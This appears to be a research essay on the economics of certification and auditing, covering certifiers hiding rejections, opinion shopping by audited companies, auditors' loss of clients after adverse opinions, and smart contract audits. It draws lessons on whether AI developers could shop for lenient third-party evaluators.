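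3. Buyers realise that a certificate from an easier certifier now means an earlier rejection, and they pay only $40 for it. Sellers average $68, less than they had at the start. None of them can go back alone, because a seller who went straight to the easier certifier would now get only $40.

If demanding certifiers published their rejections, the seller in step 2 could no longer hide a failure. It would expect $68 from trying and $70 from playing safe, so it would play safe. Sellers would be $2 better off on average. But buyers could no longer tell high-quality products from acceptable ones, because nobody would take the harder test. This is why Farhi and colleagues conclude that compulsory disclosure helps sellers and has mixed effects on buyers. They add that the case for disclosure is stronger if buyers are naive. People who take an evaluator's silence as good news would be naive in this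 sense.

A demanding certifier has its own reasons to keep rejections secret. Sellers want to be able to hide a failure, so a certifier that disclosed rejections would lose applicants. Secrecy also makes rivals' certificates look worse, because the demanding certifier might have rejected any of their clients. If the example had only one demanding certifier, it could charge up to $11.50 while rejections stayed secret, but it would have no customers at any price if it published them. Farhi and colleagues also find that certifiers would not agree to disclose rejections.

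Certifiers in this model either report truthfully or say nothing, and secrecy persists even if they care about market share rather than profit. The reason, according to Farhi and colleagues, is that "sellers choose their certifiers, not that they pay them". An AI evaluator that refuses fees therefore still faces pressure toward secrecy as long as developers decide who may test their models. Certifiers are more open when the users of the results choose them. For example, colleges decide which entrance tests to accept, and the College Board historically reported all of a student's SAT scores to them. In 2009 it began letting students choose which scores to send, and critics suspected that it feared losing market share to a rival test with a similar policy.

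An evaluator could thus publish only accurate reports and still leave a misleading public record. Suppose evaluators assess 40 models and find serious problems in ten, and the developers of six of those ten stop the assessment or keep the result private. The public sees 34 reports, four of them adverse, and puts the rate of serious problems at 12% instead of 25%. This kind of gap can arise when developers have a right to withdraw, as they did in a pilot run by METR. Farhi and colleagues cite a 2008 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission on issuers that even paid rating agencies a "break-up fee" after rejecting a proposed rating, which then might never be published.

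### When certification is compulsory

When certification is voluntary, even a certifier that cares only about informing the public has to think about who will apply. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that such a certifier may inform the public best by publishing less than it knows. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and applying costs a seller 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers above 0.8 apply, and the public learns little about the rest. If it publishes only a pass, with the pass mark at 0.5, half the sellers apply, and the public's average squared error in judging quality falls by about half. An AI evaluator may therefore keep its public report brief to get a developer to take part, rather than to protect its client.

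Harbaugh and Rasmusen expected compulsory schemes to publish more, since they don't need to attract anyone. Among environmental labels in OECD countries, they found fine grades in only five of 174 voluntary schemes but in all five compulsory ones. Five compulsory schemes is a small sample, but the US government's two energy labels show the same contrast. The voluntary Energy Star shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its actual energy use.

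Making certification mandatory changes a certifier's incentives only if sellers can no longer choose to avoid it. A ban on selling uncertified products would change nothing in Bouvard and Levy's model, because buyers already pay nothing for those products and owners of bad ones could still choose not to apply. Sellers in Farhi and colleagues' model also need a certificate to sell anything, yet certifiers still hide rejections. A rule that covered only released AI models would let a developer avoid assessment by keeping a model for internal use.

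If sellers had to submit every product, a sole certifier would no longer lose clients by being accurate. In the $20 example, all 200 sellers would have to pay, so it would collect $4,000 however many bad products it caught. Bouvard and Levy don't model such a requirement.

That protection weakens if the law lets sellers choose among several approved certifiers. Suppose one certifier passes 10% of bad products and another passes 50%. If buyers can tell the two apart, good sellers choose the strict one and the lenient one's certificate becomes worthless. But if the law treats the certificates as equal and nobody else distinguishes between them, good sellers have no reason to prefer either, while bad sellers are five times as likely to pass with the lenient one. A law that requires developers to be audited but lets them pick the auditor could therefore reward leniency more than a voluntary system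 does, unless customers, insurers or officials care which auditor signed the report.

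## Do companies succeed in shopping for favourable audit opinions?

A listed company must have an outside auditor check its accounts every year, but it can choose and dismiss the auditor. Most auditors give a clean opinion, meaning they accept the accounts as a fair picture of the company's finances. Any other opinion is called a modified opinion. The most common kind is a going-concern opinion, in which the auditor doubts that the company can stay in business. Such an opinion can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money. Managers therefore have a reason to engage in opinion shopping, which means choosing, keeping or dismissing an auditor to get a more favourable opinion.

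Researchers long doubted that shopping for audit opinions worked. Chow and Rice (1982) and Krishnan (1994), among others, compared opinions before and after companies changed auditor and found no general improvement, so companies seemed to gain nothing by shopping.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, objected that this was the wrong comparison. A company deciding whether to change auditor needs to know what each auditor would conclude this year, and last year's opinion is a poor guide to that.

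### The opinion a company would have received

Suppose, in an invented example, that a company has begun to lose money and has a 30% chance of a modified opinion if it keeps its auditor. It switches to an auditor who is more relaxed about companies in this position, which lowers the chance to 18%, a reduction of 12 percentage points. A researcher who doesn't know the 30% figure has to compare the 18% with something else, and will get the effect of switching wrong.

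| Compared with | Chance of a modified opinion | Apparent effect of changing auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The average company, which is healthier | 7% | 11 points worse |
| The same company last year, before its losses | 15% | 3 points worse |
| The same company this year, had it kept its auditor | 30% | 12 points better |

Nobody can observe the figure in the last row, because a company gets only one opinion a year. Lennox therefore estimates it. Teoh had suggested the comparison in a theoretical paper in 1992, and Lennox turned it into a test with two equations. The first predicts audit opinions:

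Chance of a modified opinion = F(a + b × last opinion + c × change + d × change × last opinion + e × finances)

"Last opinion" is 1 if last year's opinion was modified and 0 if it was clean. "Change" is 1 if the company changed auditor and 0 if it didn't. "Finances" stands for several measures, such as profit, debt and size. F is the normal curve, which converts any total into a probability between 0 and 1. Lennox estimates the weights from companies' records and then calculates two probabilities for every company, one with "change" set to 0 and one with it set to 1. The difference between them is what the company stands to gain from a new auditor, and it goes into the second equation:

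Chance of dismissing the auditor = F(g + h × [P(keep) − P(change)] + k × other reasons)

Lennox found that UK companies between 1988 and 1994 tended to dismiss their auditor when a new one would be more lenient, and to keep their auditor when the present one would be. They would have received modified opinions more often if each had made the opposite choice about switching. Earlier researchers had left out the companies that kept their auditors, and Lennox found that he would have missed the shopping if he had done the same.

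### American dismissals and the audit committee

The earlier studies that found no shopping had mostly used American data, so shopping might have differed between the US and the UK. American companies must promptly file a public notice when they change auditor, and must disclose any disagreements with the old auditor and any modified opinion from the previous two years. These disclosures make shopping riskier because investors may notice it. The UK had no comparable rule.

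In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) therefore applied the same method to 19,273 annual audits of American companies from 1996 to 1998. Auditors gave modified opinions in about 7 per cent of them, and companies dismissed their auditors in 828 cases. He left out auditors who had resigned.

He found that companies in the United States also shopped for opinions. New auditors were more lenient than old ones towards companies that had received a modified opinion the year before, and slightly stricter towards the rest. By his estimates, a company that had received a modified opinion the year before and had a 30% chance of another could cut that chance to about 11% by changing auditor. A company that had received a clean opinion and had a 5% chance of losing it would raise that chance to 7% by changing.

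Lennox attributed 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17 per cent, to opinion shopping. These companies lowered their risk of a modified opinion by an average of 18 percentage points. The other 686 raised theirs by 1.7 points. Across all the dismissals, the risk therefore fell by an average of less than two points, which explains why earlier researchers had seen no improvement.

Most companies that could have gained by changing auditor kept the one they had. Lennox estimates that the prospect of an 18-point gain would raise a company's chance of dismissing its auditor from the average of 4.3% to only about 8%. Changing auditor is expensive, and the new auditor has to learn the business from scratch.

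Companies that shopped also dismissed their auditors later, an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for other companies. They may have waited until they were fairly sure of a bad opinion, spent longer looking for a compliant auditor, or wanted to leave the new auditor less time to find problems. Lennox suggests that regulators could ban late changes of auditor.

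Audit committees, made up of board members who oversee the accounts on the shareholders' behalf, are supposed to prevent shopping. Among the 684 auditor dismissals at companies with such a committee, the committee approved 65 per cent of the ordinary ones but only 38 per cent of those that Lennox attributed to shopping. A committee that didn't approve may have objected or taken no part in the decision. Lennox found that committees met no less often when companies shopped, and concluded that many had objected.

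Audit committees' objections did not stop these dismissals. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that disapproved, either because managers pushed them out or because they did not want to be involved. But companies disclose the committee's view only when they dismiss an auditor. The data therefore omit cases where a committee persuaded managers to keep a strict auditor, so Lennox could not measure how much committees reduce opinion shopping.

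### What happens after troubled companies shop

A more favourable opinion harms investors only if it is wrong. In *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinions and subsequent audit quality*, Chung, Sonu and colleagues (2019) studied what happened next to American companies in financial distress, using 11,628 annual records from about 3,560 companies that had reported a loss or negative operating cash flow.

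*Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (American Accounting Association, 2019) classifies a company as shopping if its decision to keep or change its auditor gave it the better chance of avoiding a going-concern opinion. On that definition, 57 per cent of the companies shopped. Auditors gave going-concern opinions to 16 per cent of the shoppers and 28 per cent of the others.

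Among 142 companies that went bankrupt, where a warning would have been justified, 45 per cent of the shoppers had received a clean opinion, compared with 19 per cent of the others. Shoppers were also more likely to have published accounts containing errors. Chung and colleagues found that both kinds of failure were concentrated among companies that had changed auditor to shop. Companies that had shopped by keeping their auditor did little worse than those that hadn't shopped.

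Chung and colleagues explain this by the cost of taking on a client. A new auditor spends heavily to learn about a company and needs several years of fees to recover the money, so it can't easily afford to lose the client early. An established auditor has already recovered much of that cost and can resist the client's pressure more firmly. Smaller auditors, which had less reputation to lose and less money to lose in a lawsuit, accepted more of the companies that changed auditor to get a favourable opinion. The offices that accepted many of these companies also did poorer work for their other clients.

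The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was meant to protect auditors from this kind of pressure by making audit committees responsible for hiring auditors and creating a regulator to inspect the auditors' work. *The Impact of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Clients' Audit Opinion Shopping Behavior* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) compared 2001 with 2004 and 2005 and found less shopping after the law. But Chung and colleagues followed companies for longer and found that shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006 and then returned to its old level.

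### Staying with a lenient auditor

A company can also shop for a favourable opinion by keeping its present auditor. If it has an 18% chance of a modified opinion from that auditor and a 30% chance from any other, staying improves its chances of a clean one. Outsiders see no dismissal, public notice or change in the accounts. Lennox's American results suggest that companies can gain by staying more often than by switching, since most had clean opinions the year before and would have faced a slightly stricter auditor if they had switched.

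Shopping by keeping an auditor is harder to identify than shopping by switching, because most companies keep their auditor from one year to the next anyway, often out of habit or to save money. Chung and colleagues' definition counts any such company as a shopper if staying happened to be the better choice. Their figure of 57 per cent is therefore the share of companies that made the choice that favoured them, whatever their reasons. Mixing loyal or indifferent companies with deliberate shoppers could also explain why those that stayed showed so little harm.

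If strict auditors really do lose clients, the threat of dismissal alone may soften an opinion. An auditor who gave in would appear in the data as having given a clean opinion and kept the client. Lennox's method compares the opinions that auditors would give under the pressure they already face, so it can't show what they would have concluded without that pressure.

### Competition between local audit offices

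Since 2004, auditors of many American listed companies have also given an opinion on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors in its accounts. They must give an adverse opinion if they find a material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error going unnoticed. A less severe flaw, called a significant deficiency, does not require an adverse opinion. Auditors can honestly disagree about which of the two a flaw is, so a company can look for an auditor who takes the milder view.

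In *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) found that American companies shopped for clean opinions on their internal controls. They studied 11,361 annual records from 2005 to 2011, all from companies that had started the year with one of the Big 4, the four largest audit firms. Of these, 322 dismissed their auditor. They found signs of shopping even among 1,124 records in which a company's accounts were wrong and its auditor had reported no material weakness.

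They also tested whether competition makes shopping easier. They measured competition by how close the company's audit office was to its nearest local rival in market share, and by how widely audit fees were spread across the firms in the area. A client could more easily threaten to move when the rival's market share was closer to that of its current audit office.

Newton and colleagues found that shopping was much stronger in more competitive local markets. Companies in their sample had an average 2.8% chance of dismissing their auditor. If changing auditors could lower the risk of an adverse opinion by 12 percentage points, they estimate that a company with that average chance would become more likely to dismiss its auditor in the more competitive half of markets, at about 4.4%, but no more likely in the less competitive half. When they measured the possible gain in another way, they found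 some shopping in the less competitive markets too, though it was still weaker there.

The choice of smaller auditors also mattered. The evidence of shopping was weaker when Newton and colleagues looked only at companies that stayed with the Big 4. As in Lennox's study, shopping was more closely associated with late dismissals, here meaning those in the second half of the year.

Many regulators had hoped that more competition would improve audits. It can in Bouvard and Levy's model, but buyers in that model know how accurate each certifier is. Investors may see little difference between clean opinions from two well-known audit firms.

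Newton and colleagues found no shopping for going-concern opinions after the 2002 law, which seems to contradict Chung and colleagues, but the two teams studied very different companies. Less than 1 per cent of the companies in Newton's sample had received a going-concern opinion the year before, while about a fifth of those in Chung's distressed sample received one. Newton's sample therefore included few companies that were likely to receive such an opinion. Newton and colleagues suggest another explanation, that investors can usually predict a going-concern opinion, whereas only the auditor's report reveals weak controls.

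### Changing the person instead of the firm

A company may not need to dismiss its audit firm if it can get the partner in charge of its audit removed. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its managers similarly pressed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, to remove Carl Bass, an accounting expert at the firm who had questioned some of Enron's accounting practices. Andersen took him off the Enron account.

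Researchers can study this in China, where the partners in charge must sign the audit report. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, applied Lennox's method to 11,919 annual records from 1998 to 2012. They found that companies obtained better opinions by getting the audit firm to replace the partner before the rules required it. This worked more often for companies that were important to the audit firm's income, and less often when the audit firm was a partnership rather than a corporation, perhaps because partners then have more of their own money at stake.

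Chen, Peng and colleagues also compared the partners' records and found that when a company's opinion improved after it changed partners, the new partner had generally given clean opinions more readily than the old one. The companies that shopped successfully reported less reliable profits.

The result may depend on conditions in China, where competition for clients was fierce and investors rarely sued auditors. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain succeeded in shopping for favourable opinions by changing audit firm but not by changing partner.

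### Could the method mistake something else for shopping?

All these estimates depend on predicting opinions that no auditor gave. Lennox predicts them from a company's finances and its last opinion, but auditors and managers know much more. Suppose a bank rescues a struggling company and asks it to hire a different auditor. The new auditor rightly gives a clean opinion because the company is now safe. A researcher who doesn't know about the rescue would attribute the improvement to the change of auditor and might think the new auditor is lenient.

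Lennox's American estimates have a more specific weakness, because his version of the first equation makes a new auditor look more lenient if last year's opinion was modified and stricter if it was clean, whatever the company's finances. The 142 dismissals that he attributed to shopping are therefore just those that followed a modified opinion. Some of these companies may have dismissed their auditor out of anger at last year's report rather than to influence the next one, and the second equation would still have given a positive h.

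Anger is a less likely explanation for the dismissals because an angry company would probably act soon after receiving the report, and these companies waited longer than others did. Newton and colleagues also let the difference between old and new auditors vary with a dozen other company features, so their results depend less on the previous opinion.

*Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2018) uses changes in accounting estimates, collected from American companies' filings, rather than predicted audit opinions. These estimates include judgements such as how long a machine will last. After companies changed auditor, they made more frequent and larger changes to their estimates that raised reported profits, and those that did so were more likely to have to correct their accounts later.

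A similar pattern appears outside auditing. *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* covers large UK companies from 2002 to 2008 and reports that executives received bigger salary rises in years when their company changed its main pay consultant. But something else, such as the arrival of a new chief executive, could have caused both the bigger rises and the change of consultant.

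Even if a company changes auditor to get a better opinion, that opinion may be the correct one. Auditors can be too strict, and a going-concern opinion can damage a company that would have survived. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, distinguish companies that want a second view from those that want an auditor who will yield to pressure. They reasoned that a company that only wanted a second view would not need to pay extra, and that its accounts wouldn't necessarily get worse.

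They examined 30,333 American records from 2004 onwards, including 2,524 changes of auditor. Companies that changed auditor to shop for a favourable opinion paid higher fees afterwards and had less reliable accounts. The higher fees might also reflect the risk of taking on a troubled client, and a new auditor may miss problems because it doesn't yet know the company. Still, if companies were mainly escaping auditors who had been too strict, it would be hard to explain the less reliable accounts or the missed bankruptcies that Chung and colleagues found.

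Switching offices within the same audit firm seems to be different. Chen, Francis and Hou (2019), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, found that American companies avoided going-concern opinions by switching offices between 2000 and 2017. But the companies that succeeded tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy, and their later accounts were more reliable than those of companies that tried and failed. They also chose offices that seldom gave false alarms, though this is weak evidence of good auditing by itself, because an office that never issued warnings would give no false alarms either. An earlier version of the study, *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, also found a stronger effect when companies moved to larger offices or to specialists in their industry, which are unlikely to do careless work.

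Companies that want a more accurate opinion can therefore produce the same statistical pattern as companies that want a more convenient one. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which companies later failed or had to correct their accounts.

### What a test of AI developers would need

An AI developer could shop for a favourable evaluation by inviting an evaluator it expects to be lenient, by inviting the same one again, or by not inviting one it expects to be strict. Nobody has the records needed to measure how often this happens.

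| Needed for the test | Financial auditing | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every engagement and dismissal | The law requires annual audits, and American companies must announce a change of auditor | An evaluation can begin and end in secret |
| Results that mean the same thing from any assessor | Clean or modified opinion | Reports on different dangers, by different methods |
| Facts about the product that don't come from the assessor | Profit, debt and cash flow | Mainly the developer's own tests, many of them unpublished |
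| A large number of cases | 19,273 audits and 828 dismissals in Lennox's American sample | Fifteen METR reports in three and a half years |
| Later events that show who was right | Bankruptcies and corrected accounts | Serious failures, which are rare and may have other causes |

Public notices like those American companies file when they change auditor would supply the list of engagements. But if evaluators carried out 50 engagements a year, and developers dropped them as rarely as the companies in Lennox's sample dismissed auditors, researchers would see about two dismissals a year and would need about 150 years to collect as many as Newton and colleagues had.

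Even a full list would miss some kinds of shopping. A listed company must have an audit, so researchers can concentrate on which auditor it chooses. But a developer that commissions evaluations voluntarily can respond to a strict evaluator by commissioning none. It can also keep the same evaluator and give it less time, or refuse it access to the version of the model that would reveal the most. A useful record would therefore include what each evaluator asked for, what it received, and whether the developer invited it back.

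The developer's own test results would be just as important. Lennox can ask whether a company changed auditor when it had reason to fear a bad opinion, because its losses and debts are public. Without similar information about AI models, a researcher couldn't tell whether a developer changed evaluator to avoid bad news or because it needed a specialist in another subject.

Researchers could learn more from a small number of models if two evaluators tested each one for the same danger, with the same access. They would then see both results instead of having to estimate what the second evaluator would have found. But someone would have to arrange the second test before the first result was known, because ordering one only after a bad result would itself be a form of shopping.

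## Do auditors lose business for reporting problems?

Newton and colleagues found that companies sometimes leave an auditor who is about to criticise their internal controls. Losing a client now and then would do an auditor little harm if other companies took no notice. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, tested whether other companies notice.

The study looks at adverse opinions on internal controls because such an opinion reflects badly on the company but well on the auditor, who has found a serious flaw that managers missed or failed to fix in time, and has told investors. Earlier research had mostly looked at restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. A restatement embarrasses both the company and its auditor, so if clients then avoid the auditor, researchers can't tell whether those clients dislike poor auditing or bad publicity.

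### Counting the clients nobody criticised

Cowle and Rowe studied local offices of audit firms in the United States from 2004 to 2016, a total of 4,996 annual records. The average office had 13 clients, and in about a quarter of the records it had issued at least one adverse opinion that year. They measured growth over the next year as

(clients next year − clients this year) ÷ clients this year

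and left out of "clients this year" any company that received an adverse opinion and then changed auditor. Suppose an office has 20 clients, criticises one, loses it and keeps the rest. Its client list has shrunk by 5%, but on this measure its growth is zero, because 19 other clients have stayed 19. Any decline the measure does pick up must come from companies that the office didn't criticise or from criticised ones that stayed and paid less.

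Each adverse opinion an office issued was associated with client growth 2.2 percentage points lower over the following year, and fee growth 6.1 points lower. For an average office, that is one client lost for every three or four adverse opinions. Fees at the average office grew by 5.4 per cent a year, so the drop associated with a single adverse opinion was enough to cancel a normal year's growth.

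Fee growth was still 2.9 points lower in the second year, but by the third year Cowle and Rowe could detect no effect. Even so, after two years the office's fees would be roughly 9 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and they would stay lower unless the office then grew faster than usual. In the version published in 2022, Cowle and Rowe found that offices recovered some of the lost growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions.

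The figure for fees is less reliable than the one for clients. An audit that uncovers a serious weakness probably takes extra work, so fees would rise that year and fall back the next even if every client stayed. Cowle and Rowe adjusted for unusual fees, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all. *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*, an account of the published version by Cowle's employer, Colorado State University, gives a smaller loss of fees (4.2 per cent) and a slightly larger loss in client growth (2.8 per cent).

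### Who stays away

Client growth fell mainly because offices attracted fewer new clients, and much less because existing clients left. Other companies seem to hear about adverse opinions, since the drop was larger when the criticised company was one of the office's larger clients (2.6 points, against 1.0 for a smaller one) and when the opinion listed more problems.

Cowle and Rowe also found that after each adverse opinion, the share of an office's clients with an above-normal risk of misstated accounts fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 25 per cent. This is close to the prediction of Bouvard and Levy's model, in which owners of bad products avoid an accurate certifier. Companies with sound accounts had less reason to avoid these offices, but too few of them came to offset the loss of riskier clients.

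An office might also become more cautious after a bad year and turn away risky companies itself, which would produce much the same figures. Cowle and Rowe got similar results after removing cases in which the auditor had resigned, but they couldn't remove cases in which an office never bid for the work. The results also held when they compared each office with itself in other years, so permanent differences between good and bad offices don't explain them.

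Audit firms may penalize partners who report problems. Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, found that firms were more likely to reassign partners who had issued an adverse opinion the year before, and gave them less prestigious clients who paid lower fees. The effect lasted at least three years. Partners who inherited a client and repeated a predecessor's adverse opinion were not penalized.

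### What an auditor loses by missing a problem

Auditors can also lose business for being lenient. Later researchers cite *Do Clients Avoid "Contaminated" Offices?* (Swanquist and Whited, 2015) as having found that audit offices lose local market share after their clients restate their accounts. Acito, Pittman and Truelson found that offices also lose market share among private companies, which have less need to impress outside investors. A Big Four office's share of that market fell by an average of 5 per cent in the year after one of its public clients announced a restatement.

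Cowle and Rowe's analysis also adjusted for restatements, which allows a rough comparison with adverse opinions. Each restatement announcement was associated with fee growth 3.6 points lower, compared with 6.1 points for an adverse opinion. Client growth was 1.8 points lower for a restatement, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and 2.2 points lower for an adverse opinion. These estimates are not precise enough to establish that auditors lose more business for strictness than for restatements. But the measure counts departures by clients that restated and leaves out departures by clients that were criticised, so it probably understates the business lost through strictness relative to that lost through restatements.

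Berglund (2020), in *Do Client Bankruptcies Preceded by Clean Audit Opinions Damage Auditor Reputation?*, found no evidence that companies dismissed audit offices more often, paid them less or chose them less often for new work after a client with a clean opinion went bankrupt. Such a bankruptcy looks like an even plainer failure, and many accounting researchers had assumed that it damages the auditor. Investors valued the offices' other clients slightly less, but only during the 2008 to 2010 financial crisis and only within 30 days.

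One explanation is that companies regard a missed bankruptcy as bad luck, because a business can fail suddenly and auditors miss most failures. *Does the Identity of Engagement Partners Matter to the Market?* (Vanstraelen and Zerni, 2012) found that auditors had given no warning in 77 per cent of a sample of 963 bankruptcies among Swedish companies, mostly small and private. Yet Berglund also found that audit offices that had missed bankruptcies went on to have more restatements among their clients. A missed bankruptcy was therefore a sign of weak auditing, but the committees that hire auditors don't appear to have used it.

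### Lenders who keep score

Swedish lenders appear to use such signs. Sweden has long required companies to disclose which partner led their audit, so a lender can follow a partner's record from one client to the next. Vanstraelen and Zerni used the complete client lists of partners at the Big 4 firms between 2001 and 2008. For each partner, they counted two kinds of error: clean opinions for companies that went bankrupt within a year, and warnings about companies that survived. Partners tended to repeat whichever error they had made before.

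In the published paper, *Does the Identity of Engagement Partners Matter?* (2015), Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni found that clients of lenient partners paid higher interest and had worse credit ratings. Their summary for LSE Business Review, *The individual style of audit partners influences how firms are rated* (2016), says that a partner's record of missed failures added one percentage point to a client's estimated risk of insolvency within a year, which averaged below 2 per cent. They found no such effect for a record of false alarms, although the earlier working paper had also linked false alarms to higher interest rates.

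Lenient partners might attract riskier companies, so Vanstraelen and Zerni compared risk estimates for the same company at different times. Missed failures in the partner's record still raised the company's estimated risk. Credit raters also took a new warning more seriously if it came from a partner who had often failed to give one.

A company can therefore save money by having a strict auditor. Suppose it owes $10 million and its lender expects to lose half of that if the company fails. Each extra percentage point in the yearly risk of failure adds $50,000 a year to the lender's expected losses, which it will try to recover through the interest rate. A healthy company would accept a fair amount of inconvenience from a strict audit partner to avoid that. But the client pays the higher interest, so a lenient partner loses work only if clients work out why their loans are expensive.

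Board members who choose auditors also value accuracy when they can see it. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) asked 17 members of American audit committees to make 12 choices each between two invented audit teams. The teams differed in six ways, including the partner's experience, the results of official inspections and how many of the team's last ten opinions had proved right. Past accuracy influenced the choices most, but good communication with managers and the committee had almost as much influence, and the difference could be due to chance.

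This small experiment doesn't necessarily contradict Cowle and Rowe, because real audit committees aren't given an accuracy score out of ten for each auditor. They can see which auditors have recently embarrassed other companies, and they hear from their own managers how easy an auditor is to deal with.

### Putting both penalties in one inequality

An adverse opinion becomes public at once, and the auditor starts losing business within a year. A problem that the auditor leaves out does it no harm until somebody else finds it, which may take years or never happen. Inspectors from the American audit regulator judged 4,412 audits deficient between 2004 and 2021 but uncovered only 233 restatements, according to Doxey and colleagues, though many of the accounts in the other deficient audits may have been sound. An unreported weakness in controls is even less likely to be exposed, because a company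 can have poor controls for years without making a serious error.

An auditor that has found a problem, and cares only about money, will do better by keeping quiet if

p × L ÷ (1 + r)^t < S

S is the business the auditor would lose by reporting the problem, minus any it would gain from a reputation for strictness. L is what it would lose if the omission were discovered, p is the chance of discovery, t is the delay in years, and r is the annual rate at which it discounts future losses.

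Suppose an office earns $10 million a year in fees and finds a weakness at a client that pays it $800,000. Reporting it costs the office 4.2% of its fees, or $420,000, in line with the published estimate. It also raises the chance that the criticised client leaves from 5% to 15%, an expected loss of another $80,000. S is therefore $500,000. If the office keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the weakness comes to light three years later and costs it 5% of its fees, also $500,000. With a discount rate of 8%, the expected cost of silence is

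0.1 × $500,000 ÷ 1.08³, or about $40,000.

Reporting costs more than twelve times as much. Both figures count one year of lost fees, so counting several years in both would change the totals but not the ratio.

| Loss if the omission comes to light | Chance of exposure needed before reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|
| $500,000 | No chance is high enough |
| $2 million | 31% |
| $5 million | 13% |
| $10 million | 6% |

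In the top row, reporting a problem would cost the office more than staying silent even if exposure were certain, because the loss from exposure comes later. Losing as much business as Acito and colleagues measured can't give this office enough reason to report problems. A lawsuit, a large fine or a ban could, because any of them might cost many times more than losing a few clients. American auditors face all three, which may be why they issue adverse opinions despite the penalty that Cowle and Rowe found.

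The calculation assumes the auditor already knows about the problem. An auditor that avoids looking closely also saves the cost of the work, and it can later say truthfully that it found nothing. The calculation also treats each problem separately, but an auditor that hides many of them runs a growing risk that several will come to light together and that outsiders will begin to see a pattern, as Swedish lenders apparently did.

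### What carries over to AI evaluators

An unhappy audit client can usually move to another large firm in the same city. An AI developer that wants a respected outsider to test for biological risk has few to choose from, so it can't easily punish a strict evaluator by switching to a rival. This scarcity lowers S. But where evaluation is voluntary, a developer can still choose not to be evaluated, even if a field has only one evaluator.

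American audit offices lost mainly new clients, from a pool of thousands of listed companies. An AI evaluator has few new developers to attract, so it would mainly risk losing further work with developers it already knows. All of these developers are prominent and would soon hear about an adverse finding.

On the other side of the inequality, an AI evaluator's mistakes are less likely to be exposed than an auditor's. A bankruptcy is public and dated, and the clean opinion that preceded it is on file. Even so, Berglund found hardly any punishment, although lenders in Sweden had hundreds of bankruptcies by which to judge audit partners. Serious AI failures are rarer and harder to trace to an evaluator's mistake. A disaster traced to a model that an evaluator had cleared could make L enormous, perhaps ending the organisation, but a small p still reduces the expected loss.

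Suppose an evaluator works with four developers and values its access to each at V. It finds a danger that one developer wants left out of the public report. Publishing would raise the chance of losing that developer by 20 percentage points, so the expected loss from publishing, S, is 0.2V. If the chance that anyone discovers the omission is 2%, the evaluator would have to lose more than 10V upon discovery for silence to be the worse choice, even ignoring the delay before discovery. Losing access to all four developers would be a loss of only 4V.

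Access alone therefore gives this evaluator no selfish reason to publish. Donors who would withdraw their money, or a law that punished omissions, could make up the difference, though both would also depend on somebody finding out. The evaluator's own staff don't have to wait for that. If they would feel ashamed of hiding a danger, or would resign over it, the evaluator bears the cost whether or not the public ever learns of the omission. Call that cost M, and silence is cheaper only if

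M + p × L ÷ (1 + r)^t < S

Because no small probability multiplies M, in this example a value of just 0.2V would be enough to make the evaluator publish.

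## What happens when a security audit is bought as a marketing badge?

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. People use these programs to lend, borrow and trade cryptocurrencies without a bank, a practice called decentralised finance, or DeFi. Nobody can normally reverse a payment, so one mistake in the code can cost users everything they deposited. Thieves can exploit a weakness in a smart contract within days, whereas a weakness that a financial auditor misses may stay hidden for years. If fear of exposure makes auditors careful, it should therefore make smart contract auditors careful.

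Most users can't judge the code, so they look for the name of an auditor who has reviewed it. No law requires these audits, and nobody needs a licence to perform them. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check that independent auditors had reviewed a DeFi project's code.

Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, studied 4,108 projects launched between January 2020 and January 2025, of which 46 per cent had hired an auditor before launch. Projects with riskier designs, such as those relying on outside price data, were more likely to hire an auditor, which suggests that they wanted to find mistakes. But projects with more social media followers were also more likely to hire one, and projects already listed on a cryptocurrency exchange were more likely to hire one of the best-known auditors. Landsman and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which token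 prices rose when projects announced audits, and in which audited projects attracted more deposits.

### How a project buys an audit

The project chooses an auditor, submits a particular version of its code and pays a fixed fee. The auditor reads the code, uses software to search it for common errors, and runs it in a test environment. It may also consider whether somebody could profit by manipulating prices. It then sends the project a list of problems ranked by severity. The project fixes some of them, the auditor checks the repairs, and one of them usually publishes the final report. The process takes weeks, sometimes months. The project can then advertise the auditor's name to people who will never open the report.

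Users bear most of the loss from a theft, so a project may buy a less thorough audit than its users would want. Suppose an auditor's name brings a project $100,000 in extra income however careful the audit was. A quick audit costs $10,000 and a thorough one $80,000. The thorough audit lowers the chance of a $5 million theft from 4% to 2%, which saves $100,000 on average, more than the extra $70,000 it costs. But if users would bear 90% of the loss, the project saves only $10,000, so it buys the quick audit.

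### Are audited projects safer?

About 4 per cent of the projects in Landsman and colleagues' sample were hacked within six months of launch. Audited projects were hacked more often than unaudited ones, probably because riskier projects are more likely to buy audits. Landsman and colleagues tried several ways of removing this bias.

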